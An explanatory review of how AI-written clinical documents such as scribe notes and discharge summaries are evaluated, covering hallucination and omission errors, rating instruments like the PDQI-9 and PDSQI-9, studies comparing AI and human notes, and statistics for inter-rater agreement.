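# Expert review, error categories and feedback in evaluating AI-written clinical documents

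## What is evaluated, and by what means

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from very large bodies of existing text. In medicine they now draft documents that clinicians used to write from scratch, including visit notes, summaries of hospital stays, replies to patients' messages, therapy goals and invented cases for students to practise on. In ordinary care, a clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft. It then becomes part of the patient's record and other clinicians act on it, so a missed mistake can change the patient's treatment.

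Evaluators check whether an AI-written clinical document is accurate and complete, what kinds of errors it contains, and how much harm each error could cause. They rely mostly on expert readers, with some help from software. Developers can then use the findings to decide what to change in the system.

### The documents and how a system produces them

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025), a test suite for medical language models, lists 121 tasks that a model might do in healthcare, compiled with 29 clinicians. Two of its five categories, clinical notes and communication with patients, consist largely of documents. Other categories also include some paperwork, such as letters asking an insurer to approve a treatment. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies, of which 21 concerned documentation and 20 concerned communication with patients. Only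 nine of all 78 studies took place in real clinical care. The rest used benchmarks, old records or simulated work.

The best-known product of this kind is the AI scribe, which records a consultation, or receives a recording of one, and drafts the note. O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues describe five steps in *For the record* (2026). A microphone captures the conversation. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript that marks who spoke. A language model writes a draft from the transcript, sometimes with context from the patient's electronic record. The clinician reviews and approves the draft, and the approved text goes into the record. One recording can also yield a letter to the patient or a referral to a specialist.

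Other systems start from written material. The material behind any document is its source record, such as a consultation transcript or a patient's earlier notes. The model also receives a prompt, the written instructions for each task. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, studied a simple system of this kind at a Dutch university hospital. Epic, which supplies the hospital's electronic records, built the tool on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The software gathers a patient's notes in date order, adds the list of diagnoses and some basic personal data, and sends everything to the model with one standard prompt. Epic does not disclose the exact wording, but the prompt sets the format and intended reader, and tells the model to favour clinically relevant events and to infer nothing beyond the notes.

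The Dutch model receives laboratory results and vital signs only if someone has written them into a note. A reviewer with access to the whole record might therefore fault the model for omitting a result it never received. The researchers also scored 292 summaries as the model produced them, but in routine use at the hospital, physicians must review and edit each one. The document that reaches the next doctor may therefore be better than the draft that was scored.

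Some systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model writes a draft, software searches a knowledge base of guidelines, examples and policies for the passages closest in meaning to the request and adds them to the prompt. These passages supply general knowledge, while the source record supplies the facts about the patient. A model can repeat a guideline accurately but apply it to a patient it does not fit.

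### Grounded text, hallucinations and omissions

A statement in a generated document is grounded if the source record supports it. A hallucination is content that the source record does not support. An omission is relevant content of the source record that is missing from the document. The following consultation is invented, and its six lines are the whole of the source record:

1. The patient has had a dry cough for three weeks.
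2. She has had no fever.
3. Two months ago she began taking ramipril, a tablet for high blood pressure.
4. Penicillin gave her a rash when she was a child.
5. The doctor listens to her chest and tells her that it is clear.
6. The doctor tells her to stop ramipril, start losartan instead and come back in four weeks.

Suppose that an AI scribe drafts this note:

> Dry cough for three weeks, no fever. Non-smoker. Chest clear. Cough caused by ramipril. Plan: continue ramipril, start losartan, review in four weeks.

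The cough, the absence of fever, the clear chest, the losartan and the review are all grounded. "Non-smoker" is a hallucination because nobody mentioned smoking. It may well be true, but a statement counts as a hallucination if the source does not support it. "Continue ramipril" is a far more dangerous hallucination because it reverses the doctor's instruction. A patient who followed it would take two drugs that act on the same hormone system, a combination that doctors generally avoid because it can injure the kidneys and raise potassium. The penicillin rash is an omission.

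Two points are harder to judge. The note leaves out when she started ramipril. Some doctors would want the date because it links the cough to the tablet, while others would leave it out. An omission counts only if the missing content is relevant, which is a matter of judgement. "Cough caused by ramipril" is probably right, since the drug often causes a dry cough and the doctor's decision suggests that cause, but nobody said so. A reviewer who holds the note strictly to the transcript will mark this as a hallucination, while one who allows ordinary clinical inference will not. The review standard, which tells reviewers what counts as an error worth recording, has to settle such cases beforehand.

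Finding both hallucinations and omissions requires checking the note against the transcript and the transcript against the note. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025), two doctors reviewed each generated note. They checked every sentence of the note for evidence in the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript for clinically relevant information missing from the note. A senior clinician resolved disagreements.

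Real drafts contain mistakes much like the invented ones. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a reviewer found a summary that reported a positive result for a bedside examination of dizzy patients when the result had been negative. Reviewers also recorded 11 cases of made-up follow-up arrangements, including rheumatology and neurology appointments that the original note did not mention.

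Whether a detail counts as a hallucination depends on the source it is checked against. For *Aci-bench*, a public set of consultations with matching notes, four annotators marked everything in the notes that the conversation did not support, including a blood test date that nobody had said aloud. In a real clinic, that date could have come from the patient's electronic record, and a scribe with access to the record would be right to include it. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, measures hallucinations and omissions against a reference text instead of the patient's record. Under that rule, a true and useful detail can count as a hallucination because the reference lacks it. Hallucination rates from studies with different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

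### How evaluators judge a draft

The cheapest method is to compare the wording of a draft with a reference text. ROUGE measures how many of the reference's words and word sequences reappear in the draft, and BLEU measures how many of the draft's sequences occur in the reference. Neither score measures how much a difference matters clinically: "continue ramipril" and "stop ramipril" differ by one word, while a correct note in fresh wording scores poorly. Hartman, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, trained a model to write notes for handing patients over from the emergency department to a ward. On ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of adjacent words, the model's notes scored 0.322 and the physicians' own notes 0.088. Yet three emergency physicians who read both versions for 50 patients rated the model's notes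 lower for correctness (4.52 against 4.90 out of 5) and for patient safety (4.06 against 4.50). The team had reworked the reference notes in the same way as the notes used to train the model, so part of the model's lead on ROUGE-2 was probably shared style. A systematic review, *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models in Electronic Health Record*, lists correlations with human ratings of the correctness of clinical summaries, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking: 0.16 for ROUGE-L, a version based on the longest shared word sequence, and 0.125 for BLEU. The scores still have some value. Bedi and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between documents rather than from raters or noise. ROUGE-L reached 0.36 with clinicians' ratings, and clinicians reached 0.43 with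 one another. On the 31 visit notes in that sample, the figures were 0.445 and 0.458, but the interval around the ROUGE-L figure ran from 0 to 0.73. A developer might use overlap to spot a gross drop in quality between two versions of a system, but it cannot show whether a particular note is safe to sign.

Evaluators therefore draw on three other sources of evidence. One is the clinician's rating. A reader scores the whole document on a rating scale, a set of quality criteria usually marked from 1 to 5. In the Dutch study, eight clinicians rated pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness without knowing which a physician had written, and said whether they would trust each one in routine care. Ratings make it easy to compare a model with physicians, or one version of a system with the next, but they are much less useful for finding what to fix. A developer who saw a 3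 for correctness on the ramipril note could not tell from the score that the problem was the word "continue".

In an error log, reviewers list each error with its document, its category, a grade for the harm it could do and the reviewer's name. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* counts errors by type and severity, and also has a physician score each summary on ten attributes, for a maximum of 50 points. A well-organised, readable note may score well even though it contains a dangerous line.

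Software can also check for misspellings, faulty grammar or clumsy phrasing. Such a check can easily run on every document, but it doesn't compare the document with the source record, so the ramipril note would pass. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* reports expert ratings of patient record summaries written by several models. Qwen3-32B's summaries averaged 4.53 for grammar and terminology, but 2.60 for relevance and 2.57 for completeness. Fluent language is now so common in model output that readers can infer little about the content from it.

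Developers can use these findings to improve the system. If reviewers keep logging invented smoking histories, a developer might add a line to the prompt that forbids any mention of smoking unless someone raised it in the consultation. If treatment goals keep departing from professional guidance, the knowledge base may lack the right guideline. After making the change, the developer generates new documents from the same source records and asks reviewers to judge them again. Without this second review, nobody knows whether the change helped or whether it fixed one error and introduced another. Asgari and colleagues repeated this process in a series of 18 experiments.

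### A system with the whole loop on paper

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Pediatric Speech-Language Pathology vignettes* (Liu, 2025) describes a design with all of these parts. Speech-language pathologists treat disorders of speech, language and communication, and their students learn partly from written cases. Liu's system generates cases about fictional pupils in American schools. The user chooses a grade and a disorder, and the system returns the pupil's background, test results, two or three annual goals and notes from three therapy sessions. The goals follow the form of an individualized education program (IEP), the plan that American law requires for pupils with disabilities.

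The pupil in a teaching case is deliberately fictional, so a reviewer has no consultation record to check the case against. The reviewer instead has to judge whether the child is plausible for that age and disorder, and whether the parts of the case are consistent with one another.

General knowledge comes from a knowledge base of 44 documents: 14 clinical guidelines, 15 research papers on child development, 10 examples of well-written goals and 5 documents on school policy. Software cuts them into 3,233 passages of up to 1,200 characters, which overlap by 200 characters so that sentences keep their context. It then converts each passage and the request into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The software compares each passage with the request by cosine similarity, the dot product of the two lists divided by the product of their magnitudes,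 and copies the ten closest passages into the prompt. The rest of the prompt specifies the required fields, the match between age and grade, the wording of goals and the data that each session note must contain. Large commercial models receive a 493-line version, and small open-source models receive a 281-line version.

For feedback, Liu provides a form on which experts rate each case on four five-point scales: clinical accuracy, documentation quality, educational utility and cultural appropriateness. The form also has room for comments. A database links every form to its case, its date and its reviewer, so that someone could later calculate how far reviewers agree. A grammar checker looks for errors of syntax, spelling and punctuation and for unnatural phrasing, and it sorts what it finds by type and severity. Errors in the content fall into five categories, which the examples here illustrate:

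- developmental inappropriateness, such as a goal far beyond a child of that age
- disorder-goal misalignment, such as a goal about pronouncing /r/ for a pupil whose problem is stuttering
- internal inconsistency, such as test results that contradict the background
- violations of documentation standards, such as a goal with no measurable target
- cultural insensitivity

The system would then compile reports on which errors are common, how they vary by disorder and by model, and how they change over time. Liu intends these reports to guide changes to the prompts, the knowledge base and the model settings.

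In the study, five models each wrote one case for each of seven scenarios, 35 in all, and another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored them. Instead of the experts' form, it used four separate scales covering structural completeness, internal consistency, clinical appropriateness, and the quality of goals and session notes. Every model scored a perfect 5.00 for structural completeness. Overall averages ran from 4.39 to 4.50 for the three commercial models and from 4.18 to 4.25 for the two open-source ones. Liu reports no results from the expert forms, the grammar checker or the five error categories. Liu leaves review by speech-language pathologists for later work and states that the cases are not ready for teaching without it. The design clearly illustrates the method but is not evidence that it works.

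One of the cases that Liu prints in full shows why the missing review matters. It concerns a twelve-year-old with a pragmatic disorder, a difficulty with the social use of language. It earned the highest score of all, 4.75, with full marks for clinical appropriateness, a scale that covers the choice of test. But the pupil's result comes from the GFTA-3, which measures how children pronounce consonants, and Liu lists a different test for pragmatic disorders. The case also places a standard score of 72 at the 25th percentile. On the usual scale, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a score of 72 is near the 3rd percentile, where another of the printed cases correctly places it.

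## Quality ratings by clinicians

A quality rating, such as the 4.75 that Liu's flawed case earned, is a judgement of how well a whole document meets a criterion, while an error count is a tally of separate faults. A reviewer counting errors in the ramipril note records "continue ramipril" and "non-smoker" as two faults, and anyone can check both against the transcript. A rater who gives the note 3 for accuracy has weighed those faults against everything correct in the note, and the only way to check that judgement is to ask other clinicians to rate the note too. But a rater can also judge qualities that can't be tied to a specific passage, such as whether the most important problem comes first.

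### The PDQI-9

Clinicians usually rate quality with the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which was designed in 2012 for notes that physicians write themselves. It has nine items: up-to-date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. "Synthesized" means that the note reflects an understanding of the patient's condition and doesn't only list facts. Each item describes an ideal note, and raters score how well the actual note fits that description from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), for a total of 9 to 45. Only the ends of the scale have labels, so two raters can agree that a note contains one small mistake and still disagree about whether to score it 3 or 4.

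The developers tested the instrument on admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries. Seven directors or assistant directors of training programmes and 24 attending physicians and chief residents scored the notes and gave a general impression of each. The scores clearly separated the best note from the worst, and scores on the nine items tended to rise and fall together. The correlation between total score and general impression was less consistent, ranging from −0.678 to 0.856, so the two moved in opposite directions on at least one note. The developers called for trials at other hospitals and with other kinds of notes, and for a separate tool to measure redundant text.

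Researchers often change the PDQI-9's items to suit their material. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, a study of clinics for American veterans, dropped "up-to-date" because the raters did not have the patients' other recent notes, and "useful" because the team found its description too ambiguous to apply. PDQI-9 scores from different studies may therefore be sums of different items.

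### The PDSQI-9

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes an adaptation of the PDQI-9 for summaries that language models write from a patient's earlier notes. A panel of nine, including physicians, software developers and data scientists, revised the instrument over three rounds. Staff of Epic, which supplied the summarising tool in the Dutch study, helped revise it.

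The panel removed "up-to-date" and "consistent" and covered their content under other items. It added an item on citations, meaning links from each statement to the note it came from, and another on stigmatizing language. It also wrote a description, or anchor, for every score on each of the eight five-point items. In condensed form, the anchors are:

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
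| Cited | No citations, or several wrong | One wrong, or citations bunched together | Correct, but some statements lack one | Every statement correctly cited, with some ordering by relevance | Every statement correctly cited and ordered by relevance |
| Accurate | Several major inventions or distortions | One major invention or distortion | A statement from the notes in the wrong context, such as an over-specific diagnosis | Wrong source or timing, but diagnosis and treatment correct | Every statement traceable to the notes |
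| Thorough | More than one pertinent omission | One pertinent and several potentially pertinent | One pertinent | Some potentially pertinent | None |
| Useful | Nothing pertinent to the reader | Some pertinent statements | Pertinent, but too much or too little detail | Nothing irrelevant, but some statements only potentially pertinent | Nothing irrelevant, and the right level of detail |
| Organized | Order and grouping both incoherent | Some statements out of order, or incoherent grouping | Same arrangement as the source notes | Logical order or logical grouping | Both |
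| Comprehensible | Overcomplicated, inconsistent wording and unfamiliar terms | Any wording of that kind | Complex terms copied when simpler ones would do | Some improvement on the source | Plain language that the reader knows |
| Succinct | Wordy throughout | More than one statement repeats content | One statement repeats content, or several repeat wording | No repeated wording, but something could be shorter | Fewest words possible |
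| Synthesized | Wrong reasoning or connections | Needless abstraction, or accurate but unsuitable grouping | Facts listed separately when they could be connected | Facts grouped by theme, with limited reasoning | A reasoned overview with clear priorities |

Raters score "Synthesized" only if they think the notes call for some abstraction. For the ninth item, stigmatizing language, they answer yes or no. They look for words that cast doubt on the patient, such as "claims" or "insists", and labels such as "addict". They answer once for the original notes and once for the summary, which shows whether the model introduced the language or copied it.

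Accuracy here means that the summary is grounded in the source notes, so the rater does not mark an error if the model repeats something clinically implausible that a physician recorded. An omission is pertinent if the missing information would prompt the reader to act. For example, if a specialist asks the family doctor to order a bone density scan, a summary for the family doctor that leaves out the request has a pertinent omission and can score no higher than 3 for thoroughness. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, the omission is only potentially pertinent, and the summary can score 4.

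To test the instrument, the Wisconsin team took the notes of 200 patients, each with three to five earlier visits, and had models summarize them for a doctor about to see the patient. GPT-4o wrote 100 summaries, and two smaller models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3 8B, wrote 50 each. The team wanted a wide range of quality, so it gave the smaller models only instructions meant to produce mistakes, while GPT-4o received varying mixtures of good and bad instructions. Seven physicians trained on worked examples, then completed 779 evaluations. The five junior physicians took a median of about 11 minutes per evaluation, including reading the notes.

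Physicians' PDSQI-9 scores separated the best summaries from the worst, but this was an easy test. Even without an instrument, a physician could probably tell a careful GPT-4o summary from one by a small model told to make mistakes. The result does not establish that the PDSQI-9 can rank two competent systems. Ratings for thoroughness fell as the source notes grew longer (a correlation of −0.31), and those for organization and succinctness fell a little, which is better evidence that the scores measure something real. The physicians' scores agreed well overall (ICC 0.867) but less well on some items. Researchers have since prompted language models to apply the same instrument.

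### A well-organised note with one wrong dose

For a patient with rheumatoid arthritis who takes 15 mg of methotrexate once a week, an AI scribe could draft a clear, complete and well-ordered note that gives the dose as 15 mg once a day, which can be fatal.

A rater who notices a dangerous error might give the note 1 for accuracy and 5 for everything else, for a total of 41 out of 45 on the PDQI-9. Another draft for the same visit might be correct in every detail but jumbled and long-winded. With 3 for organization, 2 for succinctness and 5 for the other items, it scores 40, one point below the dangerous draft. The PDSQI-9 gives much the same result. One major distortion earns a 2 for accuracy, so the note can still reach 37 out of 40 on the five-point items.

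The Wisconsin data suggest that, with real documents, a total score could easily hide a low accuracy score behind several high ones. The team ran a factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose scores rise and fall together. "Cited", "Useful", "Organized" and "Succinct" formed one group, while "Accurate" was almost on its own, so a high score for organisation is a poor guide to whether a summary is correct.

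### What the rater knows

The methotrexate note gets a 1 for accuracy only if the rater notices the mistake. A rheumatologist would probably notice the daily dose, because the weekly schedule is familiar, but a surgeon might miss it. If the note had listed a 20 mg blood pressure tablet rather than a 10 mg one, even a specialist would need the transcript or recording to detect the error, because both doses are ordinary. When raters have seen neither, their accuracy scores mostly measure how plausible the note is.

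Specialty also affects what counts as useful. A surgeon may want two lines on a patient's diabetes and a family doctor a paragraph, so a usefulness rating means little unless the rater resembles the document's intended reader.

Raters who know that a machine wrote a note may judge it more harshly or more kindly than they would a colleague's. Researchers therefore try to hide who wrote each note, but the style can still reveal the machine. In *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings*, a member of the study team scored the notes with the PDQI-9. Such a rater knows the study's purpose and may hope for a particular result.

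A score of 4.2 is also hard to interpret by itself because some raters are stricter than others. If the same raters also score human-written notes, their strictness affects both sets. The comparison then depends on who wrote the human notes. A clinician who was in the room can record a rash that nobody mentioned aloud, while a physician who works from a recording cannot. Comparing the model with a physician who had the same recording is fairer to the model, but is less useful for judging what a clinic would gain or lose by replacing its clinicians' notes.

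### Two comparisons with human notes

In April 2026 Ashok Reddy and colleagues published a comparison of clinical notes written by AI scribes and clinicians for the US Veterans Health Administration. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurse care managers, wrote notes from the same audio recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who had written them. NEJM Clinician reports that six raters scored each note. It also reports that two of the recordings had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks.

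*AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (epocrates, 2026) compares AI and human notes from five visits. Raters scored the notes out of 50 on ten items, which were the PDQI-9 items except "up-to-date", plus freedom from hallucination and freedom from bias. Human notes scored higher in all five visits. For acute back pain, the visit with background noise, human notes averaged 43.8 and AI notes 20.3. The averages were 42.2 and 34.8 for chest pain, and 38.4 and 32.8 for a heart failure follow-up. Across all visits, AI notes scored lower on every item, with the largest gaps in thoroughness, organization and usefulness.

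An average of 20.3 is about 2 out of 5 per item. A likely reason is that some scribes failed to hear much of the back pain visit, and a note written from half a conversation will be poor in every respect. The ratings do not distinguish speech recognition failures from writing failures, which a developer would fix in different ways. The averages also pool 11 products, so they do not show whether the best scribe matched the clinicians, and the researchers' contracts prevented them from interpreting results for specific vendors. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics fellow at Oregon Health & Science University quoted in The Hospitalist, pointed out that the study did not test the notes clinicians would have signed after editing the drafts.

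Palm, Manikantan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, reached a more favourable verdict on one product. All five authors work at Suki, the company that sells it. They drew 97 recordings of real outpatient visits from Suki's own database, covering general medicine, paediatrics, obstetrics and gynaecology, orthopaedics and cardiology. In each specialty, one physician who had not taken part in the visits wrote a note from each recording and its transcript. Two clinicians from the same specialty, who also had the recording and transcript, then rated the physician's note and Suki's note, labelled only "Model 1" and "Model 2".

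The physicians' notes averaged 4.25 out of 5 and the AI notes 4.20. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, while the physicians' notes were more accurate, more succinct and more consistent. Raters found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes. Overall, they preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39% of the time.

Physicians working only from a recording evidently also wrote things it did not support. Some of these may have been clinical inferences that a lenient review standard would allow. Raters marked only whether unsupported content was present, so an inferred diagnosis counted the same as an invented dose, and the gap between 31% and 20% does not show how much more dangerous the AI notes were. Each specialty also had only one physician author, so the study cannot separate the effect of the specialty from that of the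 author. Raters in paediatrics and in obstetrics and gynaecology tended to favour the physician's notes, while those in the other three fields tended to favour the AI's, but this may only mean that some of the five physicians wrote better notes than others. One cardiology rater also scored consistently lower than the others. This had little effect on the comparison between AI and physician notes, since the same person scored both, but it makes averages from different specialties hard to compare.

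The two studies differ most on thoroughness and organization, where the AI notes were weakest in the veterans' study and strongest in Palm and colleagues' study. Recording quality probably explains part of the difference, because Palm and colleagues excluded recordings too poor to transcribe, while the veterans' study deliberately included noise and masks. The products also matter, since Palm and colleagues tested one scribe, chosen by its maker, while the veterans' study averaged results from 11, including the weakest. Neither result carries over to a clinic with a different product or a noisier room. Palm and colleagues also call their notes, which date from October 2024, somewhat outdated.

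### Ratings and error counts on the same records

A prompt-writing contest at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul in November 2023 produced a direct comparison of the two measures. Entrants wrote 33 prompts that told HyperCLOVA X, a Korean language model, to draft an emergency department record from a triage note, a doctor-patient dialogue and examination findings. Three physicians and a surgeon rated each record from 1 to 5 for appropriateness, accuracy, structure, conciseness and clinical validity. The organisers also counted errors of seven types, 212 in all:

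| Type of error | Number | Correlation with the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Content that the input did not supply | 75 | 0.114 |
| Wrong structure, such as a missing or needless section | 62 | −0.654 |
| Missing content | 31 | 0.138 |
| Text copied from the prompt | 17 | −0.022 |
| Wrong specifics, such as a blood pressure reading | 15 | −0.182 |
| Content under the wrong heading | 11 | 0.110 |
| Typing errors | 1 | 0.073 |

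Records with more errors got lower ratings. The correlation was −0.633, so the error count accounts for about 40% of the variation in ratings (0.633 squared). Structural errors accounted for most of this link, and no other error type had a statistically significant link with the rating. Ratings hardly varied with the most common error, invented content. A weak link could go undetected with only 33 records, but the organisers had another explanation. The model often wrote "none" for something nobody had asked about, where "unknown" would have been correct. Human records contain the same mistake, and the raters seem to have forgiven it.

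Records with errors in the possible diagnoses, the test plan or the treatment plan got much lower ratings. Each of these three sections had nine errors and the same correlation with ratings (−0.698), which suggests that the same few records had errors in all three. If so, much of the overall link between ratings and error counts comes from a few records in which the part doctors care about most was missing or garbled.

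*Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (2026), by contrast, found that summaries with more correct content items got better overall ratings, but layout made no difference. Thirty-one Flemish clinicians each checked 30 summaries of realistic but altered discharge letters. For each summary, they answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout and 33 about content, then rated the whole from "very bad" to "very good". Layout was correct 88% of the time, so it varied less than in Seoul, where a structural error could also mean that a whole section was missing.

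Nearly 70% of the Flemish ratings were "good" or "very good", but the medication section had the lowest share of correct answers and the most hallucinations. As with the methotrexate note, a document can get a good overall rating even if its drug list is wrong.

### When accuracy is a small part of the score

When a buyer combines many scores into one, a vendor can pass despite poor accuracy. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, scored AI scribe vendors before approving 20 of them for use by doctors and other health professionals. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, 2026) reports that the accuracy of the notes was worth 20 of 530 points (4%), while a vendor's presence in Ontario was worth 159 (30%). Vendors needed 371 points to pass, with no minimum for accuracy. The approved vendors averaged 405 points,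 including 12 for accuracy, so a vendor with average scores would have passed even with zero for accuracy.

Medical professionals assessed each vendor's notes on two simulated consultations and reported serious errors by the approved products in their comments. Twelve of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine fabricated content, including referrals for therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. The scoring gave these findings almost no influence on which vendors passed.

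The auditor recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias controls, and setting a minimum score for each. Supply Ontario rejected the heavier weights but accepted minimum scores, though it mentioned only security and privacy controls as the reason for the minimums.

### For and against holistic scores

Researchers at Suki argue that holistic scores, which rate a document as a whole, suit AI notes badly. Their white paper, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *researchers at Suki challenge the industry's quality playbook*, examined 84 paired notes in four specialties. The reviewers disagreed about what counts as a hallucination and assessed accuracy unreliably. The researchers add that the PDQI-9's developers validated it on a very small sample of hospital notes, years before language models could write them. They also object that it directs attention to organization and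 conciseness, when the dangerous errors are invented doses and missing diagnoses. They consider newer instruments, including the PDSQI-9, still too unreliable. They want reviewers to look for specific errors sentence by sentence, and developers to apply a statistical test before releasing a new model.

Kevin Wang, Suki's chief medical officer, gives the example of a note that says "latent tuberculosis" when treatment has cured the patient's tuberculosis. The two descriptions look alike but call for different treatment. A rater judging the whole note could easily miss the difference, whereas a reviewer who checks each sentence against the recording is more likely to catch it.

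Suki has a commercial interest here because it is developing its own rubric. But its staff have also argued the other way. Palm and colleagues call the PDQI-9 a practical, validated framework for AI notes and report that their raters agreed closely on hallucinations. Whoever makes the objection to total scores, the methotrexate arithmetic, the Ontario scores and the Flemish ratings all support it.

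Error counts don't measure how useful or well organized a note is. If a scribe gave the doctor the complete transcript instead of a note, an error log limited to hallucinations and omissions would be empty. The transcript would still be nearly useless to the next doctor, who would have to read twenty minutes of conversation to find the plan. On the PDSQI-9 it would score low for succinctness and no better than 3 for organization, because it would keep the order of the conversation. Usefulness and organization matter to patients too, since a busy doctor may never reach a correct warning on the third page. The raters in Palm's study more often preferred the AI notes even though they had flagged more hallucinations in them, so they evidently valued something that a count of hallucinations doesn't measure.

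Evaluators can keep these judgements and still prevent them from cancelling out an error if they report the accuracy score separately and set a minimum for it. The methotrexate note would then fail whatever its total score. The minimum works only if the rater checks the dose against the source record.

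## Agreement between expert raters

A minimum score for accuracy also loses its value if the result depends on who rates the note. If one clinician gives a draft 4 and another gives it 2, the choice of clinician can decide whether it passes. Inter-rater agreement is how closely separate reviewers' judgements of the same document match. To measure it, evaluators have two or more reviewers rate the same documents without seeing one another's answers.

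Two raters can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Without the recording, for example, both could give full marks to a note that lists a 20 mg tablet instead of a 10 mg one. When a question has a right answer, disagreement shows that at least one rater has made a mistake. If two raters give opposite answers about 8 out of 100 sentences, they make at least 8 mistakes between them, so their average accuracy can't be higher than 96%.

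### Two reviewers and 100 sentences

Suppose that two reviewers read the same 100 sentences of AI-written notes and flag each sentence that the transcripts do not support:

| | B flags it | B does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags it | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A does not | 4 | 90 | 94 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They give the same answer for 2 + 90 sentences, so their raw agreement is 0.92. That sounds excellent, but two people who each flagged six sentences at random would also agree most of the time, because they would both leave most sentences alone. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

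kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Each reviewer flags 6% of sentences, so by chance both would flag the same sentence 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 of the time and both would pass it 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.8872. The observed agreement is 0.92, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.29.

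Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet reasoned that raters agree by chance only when they guess, and that they seldom guess when nearly every case falls into one category. For a yes-or-no judgement, chance agreement is 2 × π × (1 − π), where π is the average share of sentences that the reviewers flag. Here chance agreement is 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.1128, and AC1 is (0.92 − 0.1128) / (1 − 0.1128), or about 0.91.

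Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The two reviewers made 200 judgements, 12 of them flags. Two judgements drawn at random from these would differ 2 × 12 × 188 / (200 × 199) = 0.113 of the time. The reviewers differed 0.08 of the time, so alpha is 0.29, almost the same as kappa. Alpha is useful when there are more than two raters or some raters skipped some documents.

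The same 92 agreements give 0.29 or 0.91, depending on the statistic, because errors are rare in this example. If the notes had many more errors, so that both reviewers flagged the same 46 sentences, neither flagged another 46, and each flagged 4 that the other did not, raw agreement would still be 0.92 but all three statistics would be 0.84. Errors are usually rare in practice. The doctors who checked 12,999 sentences for Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of them.

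Both AC1 and kappa can mislead. If reviewer B stopped reading and flagged nothing, raw agreement with A and AC1 would both rise to 0.94, while kappa would fall to 0. A high AC1 on rare errors is therefore weak evidence that the reviewers find the same errors, or that they are looking for them at all. Kappa is very unstable when there are few flags. If the two reviewers had each flagged six sentences but agreed on four instead of two, kappa would have been 0.65 instead of 0.29.

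A report should therefore print all four counts from the table so that readers can calculate any of these statistics. The counts also give two simpler measures of agreement. Of the 12 flags the reviewers raised, 4 were on sentences both had flagged, so agreement on errors is 0.33. The same calculation for the sentences they passed gives 0.96. The 0.33 is the relevant figure for a developer who wants to know whether a single reviewer's error log is reasonably complete.

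*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited three commercial AI scribes by having two language models review 5,898 suspected errors. The models agreed on 86.2% of them, but kappa was only 0.44 because both models rejected most of the suspected errors.

### Scores from 1 to 5

On a rating scale, the difference between 4 and 5 matters less than the difference between 1 and 5, but ordinary kappa counts both simply as disagreements. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements more weight:

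weighted kappa = 1 − (weighted observed disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, a disagreement counts in proportion to the number of steps between the scores. With quadratic weights, it counts in proportion to the square of that number, so a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. Alpha can take similar weights, and the weighted form of AC1 is called AC2.

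Weights do not solve the problem of uneven categories, because raters give most AI-written notes a 4 or a 5. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators scored notes from 55 cases on an adapted PDQI-9. On every item, the two groups' scores were within one point at least 96% of the time, which the paper describes as high agreement, but kappa ranged from −0.06 to 0.35 across the items. On the internal consistency item, the groups gave identical scores 87.3% of the time and kappa was −0.05. When almost every note gets a 4 or a 5, two raters will rarely differ by more than a point, so their close scores are little evidence that they would pick out the same notes as weaker. The low kappa may also mean that the notes really were of similar quality.

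In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, seven residents rated AI summaries of 31 calls about moving heart attack patients between hospitals, with two residents rating each summary. The two residents gave identical scores 62% of the time, but the average weighted kappa between pairs of raters was 0.19, and for some pairs it was below zero.

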